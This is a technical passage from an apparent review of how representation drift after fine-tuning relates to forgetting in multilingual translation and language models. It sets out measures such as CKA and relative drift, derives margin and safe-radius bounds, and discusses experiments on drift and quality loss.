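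A fine-tuned model, by contrast, starts from the weights of its reference model, so the positions do correspond. If the following layers have not changed, as with an output layer that LoRA leaves frozen, they multiply the new vectors by the old weights, so rotation matters and relative drift is the better measure. If fine-tuning also changed the later layers, they may have adapted to the rotation. A high CKA with a large relative drift would be consistent with this but would not prove it. A score that ignores rotation is also suitable for testing whether sentences keep their relations to one another. For example, Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, retrained image classifiers on new tasks mixed with old examples. The individual vectors kept drifting, but the arrangement of the images, measured with CKA, was much more stable, and the networks still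 performed the old tasks well.

Relative drift and CKA can even rank two models in opposite orders. On maths, Wu's merged LoRAs had a lower CKA than the single LoRA (0.13 against 0.37), which suggests a greater change, but also a smaller relative drift (64% against 97%). The choice of measure should therefore follow from the question:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How far have the vectors moved from where the old output layer expects them? | Relative drift, with the median per sentence |
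| Did the vectors change in length or in direction? | The split into length and direction |
| Has a whole language moved together? | Distance between its average vectors before and after |
| Do sentences keep their overall arrangement? | Debiased CKA or Procrustes distance, for each language |
| Do sentences keep their closest neighbours? | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
| Does a layer still contain a certain kind of information? | A new linear probe |
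| How similar are two separately trained models? | Debiased CKA |

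## How a change in representations changes the translation

Drift in the decoder's final representation harms the translation only when it changes which words the model produces. If fine-tuning leaves the output layer unchanged, as LoRA does by default, we can calculate exactly how a given drift affects each word. The derivation below follows Wu.

### The margin and the safe radius

Let $U$ be the output layer, with a row $w_k$ for each token $k$. Suppose fine-tuning moves the decoder's final representation of some input from $h$ to $h+e$. The scores then change by $Ue$. The margin of the correct token $y$ over a rival $c$ was $m_c=(w_y-w_c)\cdot h$, and it becomes

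$$m'_c = m_c + (w_y-w_c)\cdot e$$

This margin identity holds for drift of any size, whereas the gradient estimates of forgetting hold only for small changes in the weights. Only the part of the drift that lies along the difference between the two rows affects the margin. A drift shorter than $m_c/\lVert w_y-w_c\rVert$ cannot put $c$ ahead of $y$, whatever its direction. The smallest such distance over all rivals $c$ is the safe radius at that position.

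Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with row (1, 0) for the correct token and row (0, 1) for the incorrect one. The representation (2, 1) gives scores of 2 and 1, so the margin is 1. The difference between the rows is (1, −1), which has length 1.41, so the safe radius is the margin divided by this length, 1/1.41, or 0.71. The table lists three possible drifts, the rise in loss for each, and the upper limit on that rise, which the next part derives.

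| Drift | Length | Relative drift | New margin | Change in loss | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 63% | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| (−0.4, 0.7) | 0.81 | 36% | −0.1 | +0.43 | 1.14 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 32% | 2 | −0.19 | 1.00 |

The longest drift has no effect, because it raises both scores by one. The drift of (−0.4, 0.7) is just over half as long, but it changes the word, because the rival token now scores 1.7 and the correct token 1.6. The drift of (0.5, −0.5) makes the model more confident in the correct token.

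In a real vocabulary, the highest-scoring rival may not be the one that needs the least drift to overtake the correct token. A third token with the row (−2, 4) would score 0, below the first rival's 1. But its row differs from the correct token's by (3, −4), which has length 5, so a drift of 2/5, or 0.4, can put it ahead. If the correct token was already behind, the reference model was making an error, and there is no safe radius.

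If the program always picks the most probable token, the whole translation stays the same as long as the drift is shorter than the safe radius at every position, including the end marker. This condition is hard to meet because a single near tie between two synonyms is enough to break it.

### A limit on the rise in loss

The loss changes with the scores at rates $p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$. As a vector, these rates have a length of at most $\sqrt2$, which they approach when the model is certain of a wrong token. The matrix $U$ can lengthen a vector by at most a factor $\lVert U\rVert_2$, its largest singular value. Together these give Wu's bound:

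$$|\Delta L| \le \sqrt{2}\;\lVert U\rVert_2\,\lVert e\rVert$$

In the example, $\lVert U\rVert_2$ is 1. For a set of inputs, the average change in loss is at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert U\rVert_2$ times the root-mean-square length of the drift. The bound applies only to the inputs where the engineer measured the drift.

With a large vocabulary, the bound can be too loose to use. If an output layer has 100,000 rows of length 1, each with 1,000 numbers, $\lVert U\rVert_2$ is at least 10. The bound then allows a drift of length 1 to raise the loss by 14, enough to divide the correct token's probability by more than a million. The margin identity gives a tighter limit, because the loss cannot change by more than the largest change in any margin. The difference between two rows of length 1 has length at most 2, so the same drift can raise the loss by at most 2.

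Neither limit accounts for the direction of the drift. A small drift $e$ changes the loss by about $e\cdot U^{\top}(p-\mathbf{1}_y)$, where $\mathbf{1}_y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, so drift at right angles to $U^{\top}(p-\mathbf{1}_y)$ has almost no effect on the loss. Some directions hardly affect the score of any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found about a dozen of these among the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Drift in such a direction can still matter if it lengthens the vector before the final normalisation step, because that step then shrinks the vector's other components.

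### How drift passes through the layers

Drift at the output layer is the combined result of changes in all the layers before it. Consider a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. If fine-tuning changes both, the change in the layer's output splits exactly into two parts:

$$W'x'-Wx=\underbrace{(W'-W)\,x}_{\text{created}}+\underbrace{W'(x'-x)}_{\text{carried}}$$

A layer creates drift when its new weights change the output for the old input, and it carries drift when its input has already changed. If a single weight goes from 2 to 3 and its input goes from 1 to 0.5, the created part is +1 and the carried part is −1.5, so the output changes by −0.5. The same split works for a complete layer with attention and a feed-forward network. An engineer can calculate both parts by running the fine-tuned layer on inputs recorded from the reference model.

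The drift a layer creates depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size. The simplest LoRA update, with $r=1$, adds $\sigma(v\cdot x)\,u$ to the layer's output, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1. If $\sigma=2$ and $v=(1,0)$, the output for the input $(3,0)$ moves by 6, but the output for $(0,3)$ does not move. The same update can therefore disturb one language much more than another if their representations point in different directions.

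A frozen layer creates no drift but still carries it, and may enlarge it. When Wu trained only the lookup table, which the model reads at its second layer, drift on maths grew from 4% after layer 12 to 36% after layer 48, although every layer in between was frozen. Suppose layer $j$ can enlarge the difference between two inputs by at most a factor $L_j$, and layer $\ell$ creates drift $S_\ell$. After $n$ layers the total is limited by

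$$\lVert e\rVert\le\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\left(L_{\ell+1}\cdots L_n\right)\lVert S_\ell\rVert$$

If each layer can multiply drift by 1.2, drift created in the first layer of a 24-layer model could grow 66-fold by the last layer. The actual total can be far smaller because drift from different layers may point in opposite directions and cancel. This is why drift can fall towards the end of a network, as it did with Wu's single LoRA. Drift measured in a middle layer therefore gives a much looser upper bound on the damage than drift measured at the output layer.

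### When the output layer changes too

Full fine-tuning, as Liu and Niehues applied it, changes the output layer as well. Let $a=w_y-w_c$ be the old difference between the rows and $a'$ the new one. The margin then changes by

$$m'_c-m_c=a\cdot e+(a'-a)\cdot h'$$

where $h'$ is the new representation. The contributions from drift and from the output layer can cancel. If fine-tuning rotates the example representation (2, 1) and both rows by 90 degrees, every score stays the same, although the relative drift is 141%.

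Representation drift and changes to the output layer can also compound. Suppose the representation drifts by (−0.3, 0.3), to (1.7, 1.3). With the old output layer, the margin would fall from 1 to 0.4, and the model would still choose the correct word. The margin would also be 0.4 if the representation stayed the same and the correct token's row in the output layer shrank from (1, 0) to (0.7, 0), as might happen to a word that is missing from the new data. With both changes, the correct word scores 1.19 and the competing word scores 1.3, so the model chooses the wrong word. Once training has changed the output layer, translations can change even if the representations do not drift.

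Learning new tasks can leave a network's output layer badly mismatched with its representations of old ones. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, trained a small image classifier on ten tasks in sequence, with a separate output layer for each task. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply with their original output layers, but much less when the researchers fitted new ones to the current representations. Undoing a rotation, a shift and a uniform scaling of the representations recovered about half of this difference in accuracy. Some of the accuracy with new output layers came from features learned for other tasks. A translation model uses one output layer for all languages, and fine-tuning refits it only to the new data. Fine-tuning on German may therefore adapt the output layer to the changed German representations while it no longer matches the Indonesian ones.

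### Encoder drift and cross-attention

In an encoder-decoder model, drift in the encoder can reach the output only through cross-attention. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, write the result of each cross-attention step as a sum of contributions from the source tokens and from the decoder's own vector, which carries information about the words produced so far. Encoder drift can change what a source token contributes and, by changing the keys, which source tokens get attention.

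Encoder drift affects the translation less where the decoder makes little use of the source. Ferrando and colleagues found that by attending to the end-of-sentence marker, the decoder can skip the source sentence and rely on the words it has already written. In the 418-million-parameter M2M-100, the source also contributed much less to translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish. Equal encoder drift may therefore do less direct damage in Zulu than in French. But the source contribution was also low when their German–English model hallucinated, writing fluent text unrelated to the source. Even a small further loss may therefore do harm in languages where the model already depends weakly on the source.

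Encoder drift can also make a model translate into the wrong language, especially if its encoder receives the target-language token. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) examined translation from French into many languages. For some target languages, the encoder's vectors lay in a region where several languages overlapped, and these languages generally had more off-target output, most of it in English. The proposed explanation is that the decoder produces English far more often than any other language in training, so it defaults to English when the vectors don't clearly indicate the target language. Drift that makes the vectors less distinct should have the same effect. This could be what happened in Bérard's experiment, where training encoder modules ruined translation into 19 languages while the decoder stayed frozen.

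M2M-100 avoids this dependence by giving the target-language token to the decoder, but that position has its own weakness. In *LCS*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared placing the token in the encoder and in the decoder, using small models trained from scratch and language pairs missing from the training data. With the token in the decoder, the share of text in the right language fell by about 20 percentage points over the course of a translation, and the share in English rose by about as much. The language was more stable with the token in the encoder.

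### One wrong word early in the sentence

The margin identity compares two models on the same input, but during translation each model continues its own text, so their inputs differ after the first changed word. If that word is a synonym, it may do no further harm, but an English word at the start of an Indonesian translation makes further English more likely.

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested how much a single token in the wrong language affects the rest of an answer. They had Llama3-8B answer chat questions in 15 languages and found the token at which each faulty answer switched language. They replaced that token with the one chosen by a version of the model tuned on many languages, then let the original model continue. The share of answers entirely in the right language rose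 from 36.5% to 68.9%. Nearly a third of the answers were still faulty, so later words matter as well. The test used chat answers, not translations. In the faulty cases, English words still ranked highest in the final layers, where words in the right language normally take over.

When a model ranks a token in the wrong language first, a token in the right language often ranks just below it. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined positions where Qwen3-8B had a token from a different language among its likely choices. The wrong-language token ranked first in 57% of cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three in 99%. This suggests that a modest drift in representations could change which token ranks first in many of these cases, although a high rank does not prove that the margin is small.

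The first words of a translation can determine whether the model translates at all. In *Prefix Text as a Yarn*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave the untuned Llama2-7B the first two tokens of a fine-tuned version's translations and let it continue. Its average BLEU between English and Chinese or Ukrainian rose from 7.3 to 23.4, close to the fine-tuned model's 23.9. Random Chinese words lowered English-to-Chinese BLEU from 7.7 to 6.2, so the opening words have to fit the source sentence as well as the target language.

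Measuring drift on the reference translation can also hide damage, because the preceding words are always correct. Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, plotted decoder representations for language pairs without training data. The representations of different languages were separate when the preceding words were in the language specified by the language token, but mixed together when the words were in another language. For pairs in the training data, they stayed separate in both cases.

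### What the size of drift can predict

If the output layer has not changed, drift shorter than the safe radius cannot change the chosen word. Longer drift may change it, depending on its direction. In 4,096 dimensions, drift in a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along the difference between the output-layer rows for the chosen word and a given rival. It would therefore typically need to be about 64 times as long as the shortest drift that could put that rival ahead.

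Fine-tuning moves representations systematically, however. On the new data, gradient descent pushes the final representation towards the row of the correct token and away from the rows of competing tokens. When the model is trained on German, the push is towards German words. If the representations of Indonesian sentences move along with the others, much of their drift will also be towards German words, and a drift barely longer than the safe radius could change the language of the translation.

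The size of the drift does not depend on whether it points towards a rival word, how large the margin was, or whether the new word is a synonym or the start of a sentence in German. It therefore puts an upper limit on the possible damage, but it can estimate the actual damage only if directions and margins are similar enough across languages. Algebra cannot settle whether they are, so this has to be tested by experiment.

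## Does more drift mean more forgetting? Experiments outside translation

Most experiments on whether drift predicts forgetting concern inflection, search or image classification. They suggest that drift can show which abilities have declined most, but only if it is measured on the right inputs and against the right reference model.

### Seven languages in sequence

In Wu's inflection experiment, the 48-layer model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next learned Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic, in that order. Each language had 5,000 training examples, in which the model was given a dictionary form and a list of grammatical features and had to produce the inflected word. Wu ran the sequence once each with the lookup table, the single LoRA and the merged LoRAs. The output layer was frozen in all three runs, so by the margin identity, every change in a token's score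 came from drift.

Forgetting here means the rise in loss per token on 64 held-out words of a language, from just after the model learned that language to the end of the sequence. Amharic came last, so the model had no chance to forget it, which leaves six languages.

| Method | Drift on maths | Drift on code | Drift on learned languages | Forgetting of learned languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 26% | 15% | 39% | 0.305 |
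| Single LoRA | 97% | 39% | 38% | 0.300 |
| Merged LoRAs | 64% | 35% | 30% | 0.157 |

A rise of 0.30 means that the probability of the correct token fell on average to about 74% of its former value.

The lookup table caused by far the least drift on maths and code, yet the model forgot as much with it as with the single LoRA, and about twice as much as with the merged LoRAs. Ranking the methods by drift on each language's own words, measured from the point at which the model had just learned them, gave the same order as ranking them by forgetting. Across all 18 combinations of language and method, this drift had a rank correlation of 0.85 with forgetting.

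General text was misleading because of how the lookup table works. The model finds entries by the two- and three-token sequences in its input. Maths problems rarely contain the sequences found in inflection examples, so training left most of the entries they use unchanged. The inflection examples all share one prompt format, so training on a later language overwrote entries that the earlier languages also used. Nine layers into the model, these changes had moved the representations of the earlier languages by 31% and those of the maths problems by 4%.

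Drift on general text was also a poor predictor of performance on general text. With the merged LoRAs, drift on maths was 64% and the model solved 94 of 128 problems, up from 71 before training. With the single LoRA, drift was 97% and it solved only 32. Wu attributes much of both changes to whether the model wrote its final answer in a form that the scoring program could read. On code, drift reached 39%, but the model's correct first tokens were unaffected. The correct first token ranked top in 60 of 64 problems before training and still did in all 60 afterwards, whichever method Wu used.

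### What the correlation rests on

The correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu used one random seed and one order of languages, so the 18 points come from only three training runs, and each language appears three times. The order matters because the model learned Northern Sami and Navajo first, then had five or six more rounds of training to drift and forget. Without these two languages, the rank correlation calculated from Wu's figures is only 0.50 over the remaining 12 points. Forgetting also has a correlation of 0.67 with the number of languages the model learned afterwards, which can be counted without measuring any representations.

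Wu ran a second sequence on Llama-3-8B, with the same languages in the same order. Llama has no lookup table, so Wu added an empty one. Average drift on maths and code was again lowest with the lookup table, at 6%, against 30% for the merged LoRAs and 51% for the single LoRA. The order of forgetting was again different, at 0.69 for the lookup table, 0.46 for the merged LoRAs and 0.89 for the single LoRA. Drift on the learned languages correlated with forgetting at 0.71 over the 18 combinations, but the number of later languages correlated nearly as well here, at 0.63. The methods are also harder to compare than in the first sequence, because Wu trained the merged LoRAs on the full data and the other two methods on 1,024 examples per language.

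Someone diagnosing a single fine-tuned model wants to know which languages fine-tuning damaged most, so the relevant comparison is between languages within one method. In Wu's figures, the rank correlation between drift and forgetting across the six languages is between 0.83 and 0.89 for each of the four LoRA runs on the two models. For the lookup tables it is 0.89 in Qwen and 0.03 in Llama. Six languages are too few to make any one of these figures reliable, but the four LoRA runs agree, and LoRA is the method translation teams are likely to use. There are exceptions even in the LoRA runs. With the single LoRA in Qwen, Albanian drifted more than Armenian (36% against 28%), but the model forgot less of it (0.080 against 0.123).

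Measuring forgetting by accuracy instead of loss changes the comparison between methods. On average, the share of words that Qwen inflected correctly fell by 7.3 percentage points with the lookup table, 7.0 with the merged LoRAs and 11.7 with the single LoRA. The drop with the lookup table was small partly because the model had learned less with it and so had less to forget. After training on Navajo, the model got 6 of the 64 test words right with the lookup table, compared with 23 with either LoRA method.

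### Similar drift, different damage

Tonmoy makes the strongest case against using drift to predict damage, in a paper published on Tonmoy's own website. The paper studies sentence-embedding models, which turn a text into one vector so that a search program can find the documents closest to a query. Tonmoy fine-tuned E5, a model trained for search, in two ways. Contrastive training moves a query's vector towards the vector of the passage that answers it and away from the vectors of other passages. Masked-word training hides 15% of the tokens in a text and teaches the model to guess them.

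The table compares the fine-tuned models with the original, using CKA and the overlap of each query's ten nearest neighbours on a fixed set of web-search queries. The last two columns give the change in nDCG@10, a score out of 100 for how well the first ten search results rank relevant documents. The fine-tuned rows are averages over three seeds.

| Change to E5 | Neighbour overlap | CKA | Web search | Medical search |
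|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training, LoRA | 0.60 | 0.88 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Contrastive training, full fine-tuning | 0.57 | 0.85 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 0.57 | 0.88 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked-word training on Wikipedia, LoRA | 0.48 | 0.82 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked-word training on web-search passages, LoRA | 0.43 | 0.81 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

The loss in web search ranged from about 1 point to about 10, although CKA stayed between 0.81 and 0.88 throughout. Masked-word training did as much damage on the web-search passages used for contrastive training as on Wikipedia, so unfamiliar text was not the cause. Tonmoy concludes that the size of the drift doesn't predict whether quality will rise or fall, or by how much, unless one also knows how the new training objective relates to the original one.

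The figures support a narrower claim, that the models which drifted most by either measure also lost the most. Ranking the models by CKA gives almost the same order as ranking them by damage in both kinds of search. But CKA does not indicate the size of the loss. It was only slightly lower after masked-word training on Wikipedia (0.82) than after full contrastive fine-tuning (0.85), yet the loss in web search was more than three times as large. An alarm threshold of 0.80 would have missed every damaged model in the table.

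The noisy model is a better counterexample, but only when CKA is measured on web queries. There its CKA was almost the same as that of the contrastive LoRA, although it lost nearly five times as much in medical search. In an appendix, Tonmoy repeated the measurement on a thousand passages from the medical collection. CKA was 0.91 for the contrastive LoRA, 0.89 for full contrastive fine-tuning, 0.86 for the noisy model, and 0.77 and 0.74 for the two masked-word models. The lower a model's CKA on these passages, the more it lost in medical search. As in Wu's experiments, drift on the test inputs was more informative than drift on other text.

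Tonmoy's experiment on BERT seems to reverse the relationship, since the model that drifted more did better. Masked-word training hardly changed BERT (neighbour overlap 0.84) and improved medical search by 1.2 points, while contrastive training changed it a great deal (overlap 0.32) and improved medical search by 16 points. Masked-word training changed BERT so little because BERT had already learned to guess masked words in its original training. It had never learned to search, and scored only 7 out of 100 before fine-tuning, so the large drift came with a new ability. The experiment shows that drift from the original model cannot distinguish learning from forgetting, but it does not test whether drift tracks the loss of something BERT could already do.

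Tonmoy accepts that drift correlates with the size of the effect as long as the original and new training objectives are both held fixed. This condition usually holds when comparing languages within one fine-tuned translation model. It does not hold when comparing an ordinary fine-tuned model with one trained by reinforcement learning, so equal drift in the two may mean very different things.

### Lost accuracy and lost information

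The disagreement about drift and forgetting began with image classifiers. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained networks to classify five kinds of image, then trained them on five other kinds. CKA between the representations before and after the second task stayed high in the layers near the input and fell steeply in those near the output. To test whether the changed layers had caused the forgetting, they reset some layers to their earlier weights. Resetting the highest layers recovered much of the accuracy on the first task, but resetting the lowest layers did not. When they applied stronger versions of two common remedies for forgetting, the networks forgot less and their higher layers changed less. They also describe a training method that allows arbitrarily large changes in the higher layers without forgetting, so drift in those layers does not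 necessarily cause forgetting.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) used the same two tasks in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. After training a network on the second task, they trained new linear probes on the first task's images. The table gives the results for four of the six blocks of layers in one network, beside the CKA values that Ramasesh and colleagues measured.

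| Block | CKA | Probe accuracy before the second task | Probe accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.97 | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| Fourth | 0.78 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| Fifth | 0.31 | 80.1% | 79.0% |
| Last | 0.22 | 85.8% | 80.1% |

The network's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a new probe on the last block fell by less than six points. In the fifth block, CKA fell to 0.31 and the probe lost about one point. Most of the network's loss therefore came from a mismatch between its changed representations and its old output layer. The low CKA reflected a real change in the representations, but using it to measure lost information would greatly overestimate the loss. For a translation model, this distinction matters mainly for repair, since users still get the output of the mismatched layer.

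Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that a small loss in probe accuracy can still be nearly everything the network learned from a task. A probe often does fairly well on a task before the network has trained on it, because earlier tasks taught useful features. They therefore divide the loss by the gain:

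$$\text{relative forgetting}=\frac{\text{accuracy just after the task}-\text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy just after the task}-\text{accuracy just before it}}$$

A probe that scores 60% before a task, 70% just after it and 61% some tasks later has lost only nine points, but that is 90% of its gain. If the network's own accuracy on the same task goes from 20% (chance with five classes) to 70% and then to 25%, it has lost 45 points, which is also 90% of its gain.

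In a sequence of 19 image tasks, Hess and colleagues found that representations and outputs both lost nearly everything they had gained from a task, except that representations seemed to retain more from the first few tasks. They then trained a second network on the same sequence without the task being tested, and by the end a probe on its representations did almost as well on that task. Most of the apparent retention was therefore knowledge that the network could also gain from the other tasks. Similarly, if probing shows that a fine-tuned model still represents Indonesian well, some of that ability could have come from the new training on Malay.

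### Drift that does no harm

Networks can also keep drifting while their old abilities stay intact. Si and Qin trained recurrent networks on 18 simple cognitive tasks in sequence, mixing stored examples of old tasks into the new training. Almost every score on an old task stayed at 95% or above, but the correlation between the earliest and latest networks' representations of the same inputs fell to 0.59. They then penalized drift in the first task's representations in their image classifiers. Stronger penalties reduced the drift, but accuracy on the first task stayed about the same and the networks got worse at learning new tasks. Old examples in the training data had already protected the old ability, and the drift was part of how the networks learned. The experiment doesn't show that drift is useful in itself, since the penalty may have hindered learning in other ways.

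Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small language models on harmless data in nine languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. For five of the six models, the version trained on English moved furthest from the original but often behaved most like it.

Some of the drift comes from learning the form of the new task. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught 10,000 invented facts, such as "Bergadena is in Greece", to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In one run the invented places had names built from pieces of real ones, and in another they had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Throughout training, the researchers measured how far the middle-layer representations of real places the model already knew had drifted, as one minus the cosine similarity. In both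 runs drift rose to about 5% in the first pass through the data, while the model learned the question-and-answer format. With random identifiers it stayed there, and accuracy on known facts fell by 2.1 percentage points from its peak. With realistic names it kept rising to about 11%, and accuracy fell by 10.3 points.

In this setting, about 5% drift was nearly harmless, and only drift beyond that was associated with forgetting. The harmless part can be identified only by comparing the run with realistic names to a run that forgets little. Other experiments could use a similar control, such as a short fine-tuning run on data that teaches the format but little else.

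Kaplan and colleagues also found a warning sign that appears before training. They made two intermediate sets of names by replacing one or two tokens of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. The more the representations of the new names resembled those of real cities in the original model, the more the model forgot after fine-tuning:

| New names | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
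|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This result is compatible with the finding that related languages help each other, because the new facts here competed with the old ones for the same answers. A model that learns "Bergadena is in Greece" also becomes a little more likely to put Milan in Greece. When representations are similar, what a model learns from new data also affects its answers to old inputs, which helps if the old inputs need the same answers and harms if they need different ones. Both effects can occur in translation, where Malay sentences teach a model much that is useful for Indonesian sentences but can also pass on a false link to English.

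### Inputs, reference model and direction

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Drift tracked forgetting when researchers measured it on the same inputs they were testing for forgetting, and against a reference model that could already handle those inputs, as with Wu's learned languages and Tonmoy's medical passages. It was misleading when they measured it on other inputs, such as Wu's maths problems, or when the reference model did not yet have the ability, as with BERT and search.

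Even when drift is measured with suitable inputs and a suitable reference model, the same amount can be harmless or damaging, depending on its direction. Replay caused drift in Si and Qin's networks but left old answers intact, because training on old examples kept correcting any movement that changed them. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such correction. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues decomposed the representations of language models into features, directions that each stand for a recognisable concept. They found that instruction training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. By intervening on some of the drifted features, they confirmed that these features caused a particular change in how the model responds. A measure of total drift would combine such features with many others that have little effect on behaviour.

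In Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account of their results, a model is less likely to forget a fact that had a large margin before fine-tuning, and more likely to forget one if many new facts have similar representations. They present the account as a way to predict which facts are most at risk, not how many the model will lose. If it carries over to languages, the same drift would cause more forgetting in languages that the model translated less confidently before fine-tuning.

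## Does drift predict quality loss across languages? The evidence and how to test it

To test whether drift shows which languages got worse in a fine-tuned translation model, an engineer needs to measure how far each language's representations moved and how much its BLEU, chrF or COMET score fell. Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues collected both measurements for a model of 103 languages in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (2019). Similar figures for NLLB, M2M-100 or a fine-tuned language model are hard to find, so most of the other evidence is indirect.

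### Drift and BLEU in a model of 103 languages

Kudugunta and colleagues started from an encoder-decoder with 375 million parameters, trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs between English and 102 other languages. The data per language ranged from about ten thousand pairs to a billion. They fine-tuned this model separately on single directions into English, such as Turkish to English, for 40,000 steps each. (Their text mentions 12 of these runs and their appendix lists 18.)

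After each run, they passed about 3,000 sentences, with the same content in every language, through the old and new models. For each language, they averaged the top encoder layer's vectors within each sentence and calculated the SVCCA similarity between the two models' averages. They compared these similarities with the relative change in BLEU for translation from each language into English.

Kudugunta and colleagues report a strong correlation between BLEU loss and representation change. The representations of Chinese, German, Russian and Italian, which had plenty of original training data, changed little whatever the new language was. Representations of languages from the same family as the new one also tended to change less. The starting vectors hardly changed in any language (similarity above 0.98), while the later layers changed most.

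This is direct evidence that drift and forgetting go together in translation, but it is hard to say how closely, because the results are shown as two heat maps without a correlation coefficient. Languages with a lot of original data both drifted less and lost less quality, so the amount of data could account for much of the pattern. Drift would then mostly be a proxy for the amount of data, which the engineer may already know.

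The heat maps also mix differences between languages with differences between runs. After training on Nyanja, a Bantu language, all the languages got worse by roughly the same amount, whatever their family or amount of data. If other runs did less damage, the differences between runs would raise the overall correlation between drift and quality loss, even if drift could not predict which languages lost the most quality within any single run.

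Every test translation was into English, the target language of all the new data. Nearly all of the tested languages were therefore source languages unseen in that data, the group in which Liu and Niehues' Llama 3 lost no quality. The experiment did not test translation from English into other languages, where Gain and colleagues found chrF scores below 1.

Large drift can also accompany better translation. In Gain and colleagues' English-to-Tamil model, final-layer CKA with the original model was only 0.15 on Tamil output, although Tamil BLEU had risen from 0.92 to 12.61. Stap and Monz used SVCCA to compare their Tower models with the untuned one. The version trained on 132 directions had drifted furthest and translated best. They pooled the representations of all languages, so the result compares whole models and does not test whether drift identifies the damaged languages within one.

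### Similarity between languages is a different quantity

Stap, Niculae and Monz (2023), in *Viewing Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Machine Translation Through a Representational Lens*, relate translation quality to how similarly one model represents different languages. They wanted to explain why some languages gain far more than others when they share a model. At each step of producing a translation, cross-attention delivers one vector that summarises the relevant part of the source sentence. Take a French sentence $x$ and a Portuguese sentence $x'$ with the same English translation. If $v_t$ is the cross-attention vector at step $t$, the similarity of the two languages is

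$$\text{xsim}(\ell,\ell')=\text{average over sentences and steps of }\cos\big(v_t(x),\,v_t(x')\big)$$

For French and Portuguese it was 0.86. Stap and colleagues combine this similarity with the BLEU scores of separate models, each trained on one language and English. Let $\Delta B(\ell,\ell')$ be the score of language $\ell'$ minus that of language $\ell$. The Representational Transfer Potential (RTP) of $\ell$ is

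$$\text{RTP}(\ell)=\sum_{\ell'\neq\ell,\,\text{en}}\frac{\Delta B(\ell,\ell')}{\max|\Delta B(\ell,\ell')|}\;\text{xsim}(\ell,\ell')$$

Suppose a language scores 5 BLEU by itself and shares a model with two others that score 25 and 0. The differences are +20 and −5, which become 1 and −0.25 after division by 20. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, RTP is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. Being similar to a stronger language raises the score, and being similar to a weaker one lowers it. (The published scores, such as 0.28, are too small to be sums over some fifty languages and are probably averages, which would not affect the ranking.)

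Stap and colleagues trained a model with 93 million parameters on talks in 59 languages, in 116 directions into and out of English. They measured similarity in the last decoder layer on 2,009 FLORES sentences. They then compared each language's RTP with its BLEU gain from using the shared model instead of its separate one. Bosnian, with an RTP of 0.28, gained 20.1 points, and Hebrew, at −0.39, lost 3.7. The rank correlation was 0.77 on FLORES and 0.73 on a second test set, NTREX-128. The fit was loose for some languages. Galician and Finnish had nearly the same RTP (0.23 and 0.21), but Galician gained 16.8 points and Finnish 3.8.

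They also tested the parts of the formula separately:

| Predictor | Rank correlation with the gain in BLEU |
|---|---|
| RTP | 0.77 |
| BLEU differences alone | 0.56 |
| Similarity alone | 0.28 |
| Distance in the language family tree | −0.11 |

The text beside these figures gives 0.77 for similarity alone, apparently by mistake. Similarity helped mainly when combined with knowledge of which languages were strong. Some of the correlation also comes from the calculation itself. A low separate score raises a language's RTP, because the other languages look stronger by comparison, and it also raises the gain, because the researchers subtract it from the shared model's score.

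Another experiment avoids this problem. Stap and colleagues trained Belarusian together with the five languages that contributed most to its RTP, and separately with the five that contributed least, using equal amounts of data. On the talks, Belarusian to English reached 16.2 BLEU with the first group and 9.4 with the second. For Bengali, the scores were 12.9 and 6.2.

RTP therefore has support as a guide to which languages help each other, but it does not measure drift. It measures the similarity between two languages within one model, while drift is the change in a single language's representations from one model to another. Rotating all the cross-attention vectors together would leave every similarity between languages unchanged, however large the drift. RTP was also tested on gains from joint training, not on losses after fine-tuning.

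Similarity could still compete with drift as a predictor of forgetting, because an engineer can measure how close each old language is to the new ones before training. But it is uncertain whether similarity increases or reduces forgetting. In Kudugunta and colleagues' model, languages related to the new one were better protected, whereas in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places, the names most similar to real ones caused the most forgetting.

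### Similar representations, different results

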